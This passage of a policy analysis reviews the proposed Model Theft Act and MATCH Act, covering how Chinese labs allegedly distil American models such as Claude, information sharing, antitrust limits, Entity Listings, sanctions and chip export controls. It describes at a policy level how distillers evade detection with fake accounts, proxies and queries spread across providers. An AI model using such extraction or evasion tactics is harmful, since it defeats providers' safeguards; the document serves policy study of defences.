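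### Passing information around the government

Companies could use the confidential channel to tell Commerce about attacks and account sellers. The Act provides only for this reporting by companies. Just Security presumes that the government would share what it knows in return, as Kratsios's memo promised, but Section 4 doesn't require it. CNAS wants the National Security Agency to tell companies who is behind a proxy network and what infrastructure it uses. Most of this information would have to be unclassified because few AI companies have staff with security clearances.

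IAPS points out that the Act doesn't expressly allow Commerce to share companies' reports with other parts of the government. Officials deciding on sanctions would need those reports, and the Treasury, which usually administers blocking sanctions, has no seat on the Operating Committee. A promise of confidentiality could make Commerce's lawyers reluctant to share the reports. IAPS suggests adding a clause that permits confidential sharing within government, which seems a simple way to avoid the problem.

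It also calls annual updates for three years too infrequent and too short-lived, given how fast models improve, and proposes updates "at least annually for 5 years". Routine assessments would continue after the third update, but the Act doesn't set how often, and Commerce would no longer have to report the results to Congress. The list could stay online after the required reports end, and extending them to five years would roughly match how long it could stay up.

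The public guidance must explain how to detect, prevent and respond to attacks, but the assessment has to compare only methods of detection. IAPS also proposes that the assessment examine prevention and response, so that Commerce studies these defences before recommending them.

Published guidance could also help attackers. CNAS wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write best practices for smaller developers but leave out detection details that attackers could use. The Act protects the companies' confidential information in the guidance but has no equivalent rule for the government's own methods.

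Commerce could also duplicate its work. In October, Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would direct Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary standards against distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). Its definition might differ from the one in the Model Theft Act.

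### Antitrust and sharing between companies

A lab can hide a campaign by spreading its queries across several providers. In an example from CNAS, an attacker reaches GPT-5.5 through OpenAI, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services, so each company sees only part of the campaign. The companies could reconstruct the campaign by sharing what they see, but antitrust law limits what competitors may tell one another. FDD (2026), the think tank affiliated with FDD Action, warns that exchanges about distillation could include large amounts of user data or other information that firms use to set prices.

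OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange some information on distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The International Center for Law & Economics, citing Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the companies were unsure what they could lawfully share. The forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, later testified that antitrust law had made members wary even of discussing how to detect distillation, and that they had not yet talked about countermeasures. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), which quotes the testimony, attributes the limited sharing mainly to antitrust fears, but says commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also play a part.

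The legal risk depends on what the companies want to do. Just Security's earlier article concluded that exchanging narrow security information, such as the signatures of fake account networks, would probably be legal under the "rule of reason", which weighs a practice's harm to competition against its benefits. But that depends on the facts of each case, so a researcher who spots a live campaign may have to wait for legal advice. An agreement to limit access to new models is riskier. If several companies agreed to offer their latest models only to trusted partners for a few months, to delay distillation, a court could treat that as a restriction on output, which may be illegal whatever its purpose.

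Supporters of clearer rules usually cite a precedent from cybersecurity. On 10 April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a joint statement for companies that feared antitrust trouble if they warned one another about cyberattacks. The agencies did not believe that antitrust "is – or should be – a roadblock" to legitimate sharing, as quoted by the Association of Corporate Counsel. Companies still needed safeguards to limit the exchange of competitively sensitive information, according to Cadwalader's *DOJ and FTC Release Joint Antitrust Policy Statement* (2014). FDD thinks this requirement is why the statement has not reassured AI companies.

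A similar statement on distillation would help, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or prevent claims under state law. Congress addressed that problem for cybersecurity in 2015 by including an antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. That law fits distillation poorly because the attackers misuse an ordinary commercial service and don't need to break into a network.

Privacy law is a separate obstacle. Braverman (2014), in *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, noted that the agencies' statement did not reduce companies' liability under privacy laws. One of these laws, the Stored Communications Act, restricts what providers may disclose about their customers. CNAS therefore proposes that companies share account details, network origins and "hashed" prompts. A hash is a short code computed from the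 text, which lets two companies check for a match without revealing what a customer wrote. An ordinary hash changes completely if one word changes, and distillers vary their prompts, so the companies would need a kind of hash that gives similar texts similar codes.

As of early August 2026, the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security, though AI companies want it. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in late 2024 and opened a public inquiry into possible replacements on 23 February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

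In September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of AI companies that asked for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. He was talking about agreements to limit AI development, which raise much greater antitrust concerns than lists of fake accounts. Experts were still debating whether companies needed clearer guidance when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) appeared on 17 November.

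The Model Theft Act does not change antitrust law. IAPS proposes that Commerce's assessment investigate the legal barriers to sharing and, if necessary, recommend solutions that protect competition and privacy. The proposal is cautious, and companies could wait six months for the findings and much longer for any change in the law.

A separate Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information about certain AI security risks. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in July. The risks include distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by entities they control, if it seriously threatens national security. The exemption would not cover price-fixing or exchanging price and cost information. Companies could also agree to delay or limit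 a model's release if they first notified the Justice Department.

The exemption gives companies only limited protection. A company that was sued would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing the risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of its action serving other ends. AI companies have a commercial interest in stopping distillation, so a plaintiff could argue that they were protecting their revenue as well as national security. The bill also does not change the Stored Communications Act.

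## The penalties the Act would allow, and whether they would deter

Being named on the public list of attackers would carry no legal penalty in itself, but Section 5 of the Model Theft Act provides two penalties that could follow, neither of them automatic. Officials would have to vote on whether to add the attackers to the Entity List, which would restrict their purchases of American technology. The president could also choose to impose blocking sanctions, which would freeze the attackers' property and bar Americans from dealing with them.

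### The vote on the Entity List

The Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS would have 210 days from enactment to get a majority decision from the End-User Review Committee. The committee includes Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and the Treasury where appropriate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

The vote would extend to affiliates, which the U.S. House bill defines by ownership of 50 per cent or more "in the aggregate, directly or indirectly". If two attackers owned 30 and 25 per cent of a data-centre company, their combined stake would probably make it an affiliate. Just Security describes this clause as a precaution against labs that work through nominally separate companies. A lab could still buy through a friendly company in which it holds a 49 per cent stake or no stake at all.

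The Act leaves the terms of each listing to the committee. BIS set strict terms in November 2026, for example, when it listed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and six other firms in south-east Asia because of the risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users. It requires a licence for every item subject to US export rules and applies a presumption of denial, which means it refuses unless the applicant shows why it should agree. Those rules cover American goods, software and technology wherever they are, so a distributor in Singapore needs a licence to supply these firms, just as a seller in California does.

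A penalized AI lab would mainly lose access to American chips. According to Lawfare, DeepSeek tried and failed to train its V4 model on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia's, though it runs the finished model on Huawei hardware. Losing American chips would therefore hurt its training more than its service to customers. Alibaba, which designs its own chips, could also lose American design software.

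US rules already restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China, so a listing would matter most for labs that still buy older chips, servers or software legally. IAPS cites reports that DeepSeek trained V4 inside China on Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line. If those reports are true, DeepSeek had already got around one ban, and a second would achieve little without better enforcement.

A listing also does little to stop distillation, since a lab can send questions to Claude over the internet without importing a chip. Hansen (2026) argues in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that a listing would require American AI companies to refuse traffic from the listed firm's internet addresses. That goes further than the terms BIS set for Megaspeed, which concern items. Hansen supports the Act but concedes that a listed lab could open new accounts.

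### Blocking sanctions

Under the sanctions clause, the president could freeze an identified entity of concern's property and prohibit all transactions in it, if the property is in the United States or in an American's possession or control. A sanctioned lab would still own the property but could not use it. American banks would have to stop the lab's payments, and American cloud companies could not rent it computing power. The Treasury also treats a company as blocked if blocked parties own 50 per cent or more of it.

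The table compares how the two penalties would affect a lab if BIS imposed strict terms. Other rules might still restrict what the table shows as allowed.

| What the lab might do | After an Entity Listing | After blocking sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Buy US-controlled chips, servers or software | Needs a licence, which BIS would usually refuse | American sellers could not deal with it |
| Rent computing from an American cloud company | Allowed if the company transfers no controlled items | Forbidden |
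| Use an American bank or payment firm | Allowed | Forbidden, and the bank must freeze its money |
| Raise money from American investors | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Query American models through false accounts | Not prevented | Forbidden, but disguised accounts could get through |
| Publish a model's weights | Allowed | Not prevented, but American users would face legal doubts |

The penalties would hurt some labs more than others. A start-up with Chinese customers and Chinese investors may have almost nothing that the United States could reach. Alibaba has far more to lose because its shares trade in New York and it has an international cloud business. So do the Americans who invest in it or trade with it.

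The exceptions to the sanctions would not help an AI lab much. They cover sales of food, medicine and medical devices, humanitarian aid, and authorized American intelligence, law-enforcement and security work. There is also an exception that lets the government admit foreigners when its agreement with the United Nations requires it, although the sanctions clause concerns property and doesn't ban anyone from entering the country.

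Anyone who broke the sanctions would face IEEPA's ordinary penalties. The civil maximum is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful offenders could be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years.

The Treasury can impose civil fines on companies that did not know they were dealing with a blocked party. If the president blocked a lab that then reached Claude through a proxy, Anthropic could in theory be liable for serving it. The Treasury would probably be lenient towards a company deceived by its customer, but AI companies would still have a strong reason to check their customers' identities more thoroughly.

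### Whom the vote could miss

Read literally, Section 5 does not provide for an Entity List vote on parties identified only in the first assessment. The vote concerns parties identified as having conducted or facilitated attacks "after the date of the completion of the assessment", and the text then refers only to the later, routine assessments. The sanctions clause, by contrast, refers to the first assessment as well.

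If the Act took effect on 1 January 2027, the first assessment would be due by 30 June and the committee's vote by 30 July. If Commerce took all the time allowed, the compulsory vote would cover only attacks from the last 30 days, and only if a routine assessment had already identified the attackers. A lab that Commerce named in June for two years of attacks might escape the vote, although the president could still freeze its property.

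Such a rule could serve to warn labs and punish only those that carried on, but a month is a very short test of good behaviour, and Section 5 sets no date for any later vote. Just Security and IAPS both describe the vote as covering the parties identified under Section 4 generally, which is probably what the drafters meant. The committee could also use its existing powers to list a lab that the rule missed, so the gap affects only its duty to vote. Congress could close the gap by mentioning the first assessment in the Entity List clause and requiring a new vote after each annual report.

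The two clauses also differ on account sellers. The compulsory vote covers "entities", while the sanctions cover only "entities of concern". A Singaporean reseller that has no Chinese owner or controller and extracts nothing itself could therefore face an Entity Listing but not blocking sanctions. IAPS recommends using "entities of concern" in both places for consistency, but that seems too small a benefit to justify removing the reseller from the compulsory vote.

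### Powers the government already has

The government does not need the Act to put a Chinese lab on the Entity List. In the Megaspeed case, BIS relied on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that diversion had occurred. BIS has already listed Chinese AI organizations, including SenseTime in 2019 and Zhipu, now Z.ai, in January 2025. CyberScoop reported that BIS gave the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence a presumption of denial. None of these listings was for distillation.

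A vote does not guarantee a listing either. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025. By June 2026 the administration had still not listed them, because it was wary of worsening relations with Beijing. The Act requires the committee to determine whether a party "should be added", but Section 5 sets no deadline for adding it. Another bill in the package, H.R. 8169, would set a 30-day limit for Entity List votes, but this would not have helped in DeepSeek's case because the delay came after the vote.

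Another option is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA), which allows sanctions on foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets. The State Department first used it on 24 February 2026, when it sanctioned a Russian national, Sergey Zelenyuk, and two companies for trading in stolen hacking tools, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Baker McKenzie reports that the Treasury also sanctioned Zelenyuk and several associates under Executive Order 13694, which covers malicious cyber activity.

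Foley & Lardner's *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft* calls this a notable shift, since lawsuits and prosecutions often fail when the thieves are abroad. PAIPA can also reach people who finance a theft. On 19 October the State Department used it to sanction five Chinese entities connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. They included Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and MiraclePlus, a venture-capital firm that had given it seed money, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). The Model Theft Act has no similar provision for investors.

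Ding had copied thousands of pages of confidential files, which is conventional theft. Whether distillation counts as theft of trade secrets is less clear. The agencies behind September's advisory seemed to think it does, though an advisory doesn't decide the legal question. Lyngaas, in *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, reported the agencies' charge as theft of trade secrets.

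The Model Theft Act's main contribution is to define extraction attacks as conduct that can itself justify sanctions, so officials would not have to prove that a model's outputs were secret. But its sanctions clause may add less than it appears to. IEEPA normally requires the president to declare a national emergency first, and unlike some sanctions laws, the clause does not waive that step. A president willing to declare an emergency over distillation could probably block the labs' property without the Act.

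### What Washington threatened and did

In April the administration promised only to explore ways of holding distillers accountable. It became more specific in July, after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that matched the most advanced American ones. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would examine leading Chinese open-weight models for stolen intellectual property. "We have the ability to sanction them because of this theft," Bessent told Fox Business, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). Axios had reported the day before that officials were considering a ban on all Chinese open-source models, but officials distanced themselves from that report.

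Kratsios made his accusation against Moonshot over Anthropic's Fable model the next day, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official also said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia's chief executive disputed this.

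China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July. It called the American approach "AI hegemony" and promised "all necessary measures" against actions that substantially harmed China's interests, according to the state-owned China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). The ministry also alleged a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. This comparison is weak where the Chinese models are open-weight and their licences allow distillation, since the American complaint concerns false accounts and closed models. The comparison is fairer as a reply to American officials who treat distillation itself as theft.

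After the September advisory, the ministry called the new accusations "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). It also objected to October's PAIPA sanctions and again promised "necessary measures" without naming any, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026).

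The November actions concerned access to chips. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has used licence requirements to restrict Chinese companies' use of large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Megaspeed listings followed within a week. One of the listed firms, Speedmatrix, had reportedly operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Malaysia. Anthropic attributes more distillation to Alibaba than to any other company, so the government may have hurt an accused lab by listing one of its suppliers.

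As of early December, the administration had announced no sanctions or Entity Listing against a Chinese lab for distillation.

### Whether optional penalties give bargaining power

An article in Just Security argues that the president's discretion is an advantage because the aim is to make the labs stop. A president who can choose whether to impose sanctions can delay them, attach conditions or combine them with diplomacy. If a lab abandoned its fake accounts and made commitments that the government could verify, the president could decline to sanction it. Mandatory sanctions would remove that incentive to stop. The article proposes escalating gradually from Entity Listings to intermediate measures under IEEPA and, if necessary, to full blocking.

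This bargain would be hard to police. A lab that promised to stop could hire an intermediary, and American companies would have to work out whether the new traffic came from the same lab. The threat must also be credible, and sceptics point to a long history of disappointing American responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property, which Just Security calls "a fair warning". The stalled DeepSeek listing supports them, because officials had finished the process and the administration still held back.

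Beijing can also retaliate if the United States imposes penalties. On 8 June the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies, which can restrict their access to federal contracts. Two weeks later China imposed export and procurement restrictions on 56 American entities, probably in response, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). A president who froze Alibaba's property would have to expect harsher retaliation.

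Making the sanctions mandatory might not ensure that they are used. PAIPA requires the president to sanction companies that the government identifies as trade-secret thieves, unless the president grants a waiver. It became law in January 2023 but went unused for three years, because officials could avoid sanctions by identifying nobody. The Model Theft Act would make that harder by requiring Commerce to complete an assessment and report the attackers to Congress. These reports may put more pressure on a reluctant president than the sanctions clause does. Congress could add to that pressure by requiring the End-User Review Committee to explain any vote against a listing, which Section 5 does not do.

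### Evidence on what changes the labs' behaviour

Public accusations alone have not stopped DeepSeek and Moonshot. Anthropic and the State Department had both named them by the end of April, yet by Anthropic's count the labs took far more from Claude in the summer than in the earlier campaigns. Better detection may explain part of the increase.

Entity Listings have a mixed record too. Zhipu and SenseTime were on the list before Anthropic accused them of distilling Claude. This is limited evidence against the Act, because BIS listed them for other reasons and not distilling Claude would not have got them removed. A listing tied to distillation, with a clear way to end it, would be a fairer test. Still, Zhipu shows that a listed lab can keep building large models.

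Just Security argues that companies' own defences cannot change the labs' incentives, because distillation brings large benefits at little cost. Recent defences seem to have reduced the benefits. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic said in October that its new safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99 per cent less data to harvest, and that the reasoning text they extracted had fallen by a factor of 10 to 100. Some developers had to update their software, and the filters could block a small share of harmless requests, under 0.1 per cent. These are Anthropic's own early figures, and the labs will look for ways round the safeguards.

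Reporting from the Chinese side offers some confirmation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but that safeguards against distillation helped to delay it, according to a person familiar with the matter. The same person said that the new computing rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. The sources are anonymous, and a lab might have its own reasons to blame Washington for a delay.

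Even so, the safeguards made Claude harder to copy and the rule made computing power harder to rent, whether or not the labs wanted to change. In the spring IAPS had urged the government to consider the link between distillation and remote access to chips, but the Model Theft Act does not address it. An Entity Listing would help most if it closed a lab's remaining routes to computing power, and would probably do little if it only signaled disapproval.

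### The costs at home and the models already published

Industry groups have complained about the compliance burden on cloud companies, and Just Security considers this legitimate. If a lab were added to the Entity List, cloud companies, model platforms and services that pass requests to other companies' models would have to screen their customers for the lab and its affiliates. Blocking sanctions would also disrupt payments, hosting and licences.

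American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models would face the hardest legal questions. If the president blocked Moonshot, Anysphere could not pay it for services, but Anysphere might already have the weights on its own servers, under a licence that requires no payment. Lawyers could argue that the licence is a continuing dealing with Moonshot's property. Anysphere could answer that it no longer deals with Moonshot, or that published weights are "informational materials", which IEEPA does not let the president regulate. Just Security recommends that the government prepare general licences, which permit a whole class of transactions, and periods for winding down contracts.

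Many companies could be affected. China's Commerce Ministry noted in July that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off Chinese open models. The ministry has an interest in publicizing that request, but the models are popular with American businesses because they are capable and cheap.

Sanctions on a lab also cannot stop others from using what it has already published. Just Security cites an analysis by the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, which found that capabilities extracted by a few labs spread to others through published techniques and open-weight releases. If a second Chinese lab trained its model on Kimi K3 and never used Claude, it would not have carried out an extraction attack, since K3 is open. The Act's penalties would not apply to that lab unless it belonged to an attacker. Just Security also raises the concern that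 the capabilities will eventually pass into Chinese military and intelligence systems in the same way.

IAPS's proposed response includes barring federal agencies from using any model developed by an entity of concern, with exemptions for national security and research. But every company located in China is an entity of concern under the Act, so the ban would also cover Chinese developers that had never distilled an American model. It wouldn't stop private companies or foreign governments from using these models.

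## The MATCH Act and chipmaking tools

A Chinese lab that cannot get Nvidia's chips can turn to chips made in China, such as Huawei's Ascend series. Chinese plants make their most advanced chips largely on imported machines, most of which come from American, Dutch and Japanese companies. The MATCH Act (H.R. 8170) would cut off many of those machines, along with their spare parts and the engineers who maintain them. Congress can order American companies to stop selling, so most of the dispute is about what the bill would do about foreign companies.

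Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026 with ten cosponsors, five from each party. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) names John Mannion, a New York Democrat, as its co-leader. By June it had 19 Republican and nine Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

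### What the machines do

A chip plant builds chips in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate onto a light-sensitive coating. Other machines etch away the material the coating no longer protects, deposit thin films of metal or insulator, and inspect the result. An advanced chip takes dozens of these rounds, and each pattern must line up with the one below to within a few millionths of a millimetre, an alignment engineers call "overlay".

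Printing the finest patterns on a chip requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, and it has never shipped one to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of them, called immersion machines, sharpen the image by putting water between the lens and the silicon. A plant can also expose the same layer several times to print finer details than one pass allows. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has made advanced chips for Huawei this way, so the argument over exports has moved from EUV to DUV.

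ASML and Japan's Nikon sell immersion machines. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, makes equipment for coating, etching and deposition, and competes with the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research. KLA, another American firm, leads in inspection. AI processors also need stacks of memory chips joined by vertical wires called through-silicon vias, which plants make with specialized etching and deposition tools.

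### The gap that an American ban leaves

If Washington stops Applied Materials from selling an etching machine to a Chinese plant but Tokyo Electron can still sell one, the plant gets its machine and only the American company loses business. Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, complained at the markup that allies were "backfilling that market in China", often with tools built with American software and components.

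In the speech, published in *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (Office of Rep. Michael McCaul, 2026), McCaul credited the first Trump administration with a signed agreement to keep the most advanced Dutch and Japanese machines out of China. He said the Biden administration then restricted American companies and trusted the allies to follow, but that they did not. This is unfair to the allies, because the Netherlands limited exports of some DUV machines in 2023 and Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment the same year. His complaint is stronger with regard to the sales and servicing that the Dutch and Japanese rules still allow. McCaul also wrongly named Tokyo Electron as a maker of advanced lithography machines.

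### Which machines and which buyers

On 22 April the committee worked from a complete replacement text offered by Baumgartner, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would restrict shipments of certain machines to anywhere in China, as well as all purchases by certain Chinese plants.

The MATCH Act would restrict "key chokepoint" equipment. A machine or component qualifies if American export law can reach it and no country of concern makes a comparable product in high volume. The Commerce and State departments would have 90 days to list this equipment and would review the list every year for five years. They would have to consider certain components, including DUV light sources, optics, lasers and electrostatic chucks, which hold the silicon in place. If they left one out, they would have to explain why and certify that the government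 had no information suggesting it belonged on the list.

The list would automatically include any equipment for which the United States or an ally already applies a presumption of denial throughout a country of concern, as well as two existing categories of controlled chipmaking tools. It would also include a class of DUV lithography machines for which the bill sets aside one of the technical limits in current rules. That limit appears to concern overlay, so the clause would cover immersion machines that are less precise than those now under the tightest controls.

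The countries of concern are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the Secretary of State could add others under American arms embargoes. Exporters would need a licence to send key equipment anywhere in these countries, and officials would deny applications by default. The exception is for existing plants owned and operated by a company from outside these countries. For example, South Korea's Samsung could keep buying machines for its existing memory plant in Xi'an, but not for a new one next door.

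The bill is stricter on "key semiconductor manufacturing facilities", which fall into three groups:

- plants in a country of concern that make advanced chips (roughly, processors of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or later, and the densest memory), with the same exception for existing foreign-owned plants;
- facilities of SMIC and the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC, if American end-user or end-use controls already restricted them on 1 January 2026;
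- facilities of any company that makes chipmaking tools and has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a country of concern.

For these buyers, the restrictions cover every "applicable item", meaning anything that American export law can be extended to cover. Read literally, that could include an office printer. The third group is meant to stop China from replacing the machines it can no longer import. Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC also buy foreign components, which they would lose access to.

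Anyone servicing an applicable item at a key facility would need a licence too. Servicing includes installation, repair, calibration, software updates, training and advice, whether in person or remote. This could matter as much as the ban on sales, because China already has many of these machines. Lithography machines need regular adjustment and new parts, so a plant that lost the help of the manufacturer's engineers would probably produce fewer usable chips over time.

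### The allies' deadline

American diplomats would begin asking allied governments to adopt equivalent controls as soon as the Act became law. The committee's text gives the allies 240 days. The bill as introduced gave them 150 days, a figure McCaul still cited at the markup and news reports were repeating in November.

If the Act took effect on 1 January 2027, officials would have to finish the first equipment review by 1 April and report to Congress on the talks by 1 May. By 29 August they would have to certify that every allied supplier country had put matching controls in place, or give Congress a list of those that had not. The Secretary of Commerce could extend the August deadline once, by up to 60 days, to as late as 28 October, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching the controls.

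An allied supplier country is any country, other than a country of concern, that produces key equipment. The group probably includes Germany as well as the Netherlands and Japan, because components count as key equipment and Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines in Germany.

Commerce would then extend American controls to the countries on the list. Their companies would need American permission to send key equipment to China, could not send any applicable item to a key facility, and would need a licence to service equipment there. BIS would write to the affected toolmakers' chief executives to explain their new obligations and the penalties. The toolmakers would have little chance of challenging the rules in court, because the bill applies ECRA's exemption from the usual procedures for public comment and judicial review.

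Once an ally adopted matching controls, officials could lift American controls on its exports. If officials found that the ally had later weakened its controls, they would have to reimpose the American ones within 60 days. The Act would expire after five years.

A clause near the end of the Act could weaken these requirements. It provides that nothing in the Act directs officials to enact "unilateral controls" that an ally's controls do not match in practical effect. It is presumably meant to protect American toolmakers from facing a ban alone. But the Act also requires new American controls by day 240, whether or not the allies have agreed. If the Netherlands refused, a reluctant administration could argue that the clause excused it from tightening the rules on Applied Materials, and then do little about ASML either.

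### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

American export rules cover some foreign-made goods. For most foreign-made goods bound for China, the rules apply if controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of the product's value. Under the foreign direct product rule, a product made entirely abroad can also be covered if it is the "direct product" of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product.

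In 2020 BIS extended this rule to chips made for Huawei. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, used American tools and software, so it stopped making Huawei's chips even though neither company was American. In December 2024 BIS applied a similar rule to chipmaking tools, but exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and other countries. The MATCH Act lists removing such exemptions as one way Commerce could extend its controls.

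The Act would also cover more foreign products than the existing tests do. A foreign product would count as an applicable item if it contains any controlled American content, or if it contains chips "presumptively" designed or made with American technology. Nearly all modern chips depend on American design software or tools at some stage. Even if ASML replaced every American part in a machine, the machine could still fall under American jurisdiction because of the chips in its control system.

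Suppose ASML builds an immersion machine in the Netherlands and sells it to SMIC for a plant in Shanghai. The Dutch government now decides whether to license the export. ASML makes light sources for its DUV machines in San Diego, so this machine contains American content and is an applicable item under the bill. It is also key chokepoint equipment, because the bill automatically lists this class of lithography machine, and SMIC's plant is a key facility.

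If the Netherlands adopted matching controls by day 240, the Dutch authorities would presumably refuse the export and Washington would have no reason to intervene. If the Netherlands did not, Commerce could control the machine directly. ASML would then need an American licence as well as a Dutch one, and shipping without the American licence would break American law. Civil fines under ECRA can reach twice the value of the transaction, or $120 million for a $60 million machine.

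Commerce could instead forbid the export of the light source from San Diego for use in a machine bound for China. This would put a condition on the sale of an American part without claiming authority over the Dutch machine. Jurisdiction would be clearer and enforcement easier, since the part has to leave an American factory. But the rule would work only while ASML depends on that part, and it would give foreign toolmakers a reason to find suppliers outside the United States.

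ASML's engineers would also need an American licence to repair similar machines already in SMIC's plant or to update their software from the Netherlands.

### What changed in committee, and the Senate bill

The original House version of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* was tougher in most respects (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The Senate counterpart, S. 4281, stays closer to that version (U.S. Senate, 2026). Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the Senate bill on 13 April with Andy Kim, Jim Risch and Chuck Schumer, giving it two sponsors from each party.

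| | House bill as introduced | Committee's substitute | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | Up to 90 days |
| Licences for key equipment | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Policy of denial |
| Servicing at key facilities | Policy of denial | Licence needed, no clear standard | Policy of denial |
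| Names all immersion DUV machines | Yes | No, uses technical categories | Yes |
| Restricts Huawei and Hua Hong by name | Yes | No | Yes |
| Restricts partners of the named firms | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expires | After five years | After five years | No expiry date |

Applicants can try to persuade officials to grant a licence under a presumption of denial, but not under a policy of denial. The substitute requires a licence for servicing but doesn't set a test for granting it. Under a later clause, officials must review these licences "under the same standard", but it is unclear whether that means a presumption of denial. The answer could determine whether ASML's engineers can keep working in Chinese plants.

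The substitute also dropped some tools that the original bill had listed, including equipment for making through-silicon vias, although existing categories may still cover those tools. It removed a statement naming 15 Chinese companies, most of which would still be restricted as chipmakers or toolmakers. Hua Hong, which mainly makes older kinds of chips, may benefit most.

The amended bill fixes a serious problem by dropping a restriction on any company, Chinese or not, that had a joint venture, research agreement or technology-transfer agreement with one of the targeted firms. Under that provision, the ban could have covered the European plants of a European chipmaker that had licensed a process to Hua Hong. The Senate bill still contains the provision.

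Under the original and Senate bills, officials would compare Chinese tools with foreign ones as of the date of enactment. The substitute also drops that date, so a tool could come off the list once a Chinese company made a good equivalent in quantity. The automatic categories would remain.

The Senate bill defines the comparison more precisely. Chinese toolmakers would have to be able to meet 75 per cent of demand from all countries of concern, and advanced chipmakers elsewhere would have to find their product at least as attractive as the market leader's. Few Chinese tools are likely to meet both conditions soon.

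Under the Senate bill, officials could extend American controls to each allied country only after certifying that they had exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially harm national security. The House bill requires no such certification. The Senate version therefore gives a cautious administration more room to avoid confronting allies, even though it sets a shorter deadline.

The MATCH Act also has a drafting error. Diplomats would ask an ally to control the "covered" equipment, but officials could certify that the ally had complied only if they found that it controlled all chipmaking equipment. If an ally did exactly what Washington asked, officials could not certify either that it had complied or that it had refused.

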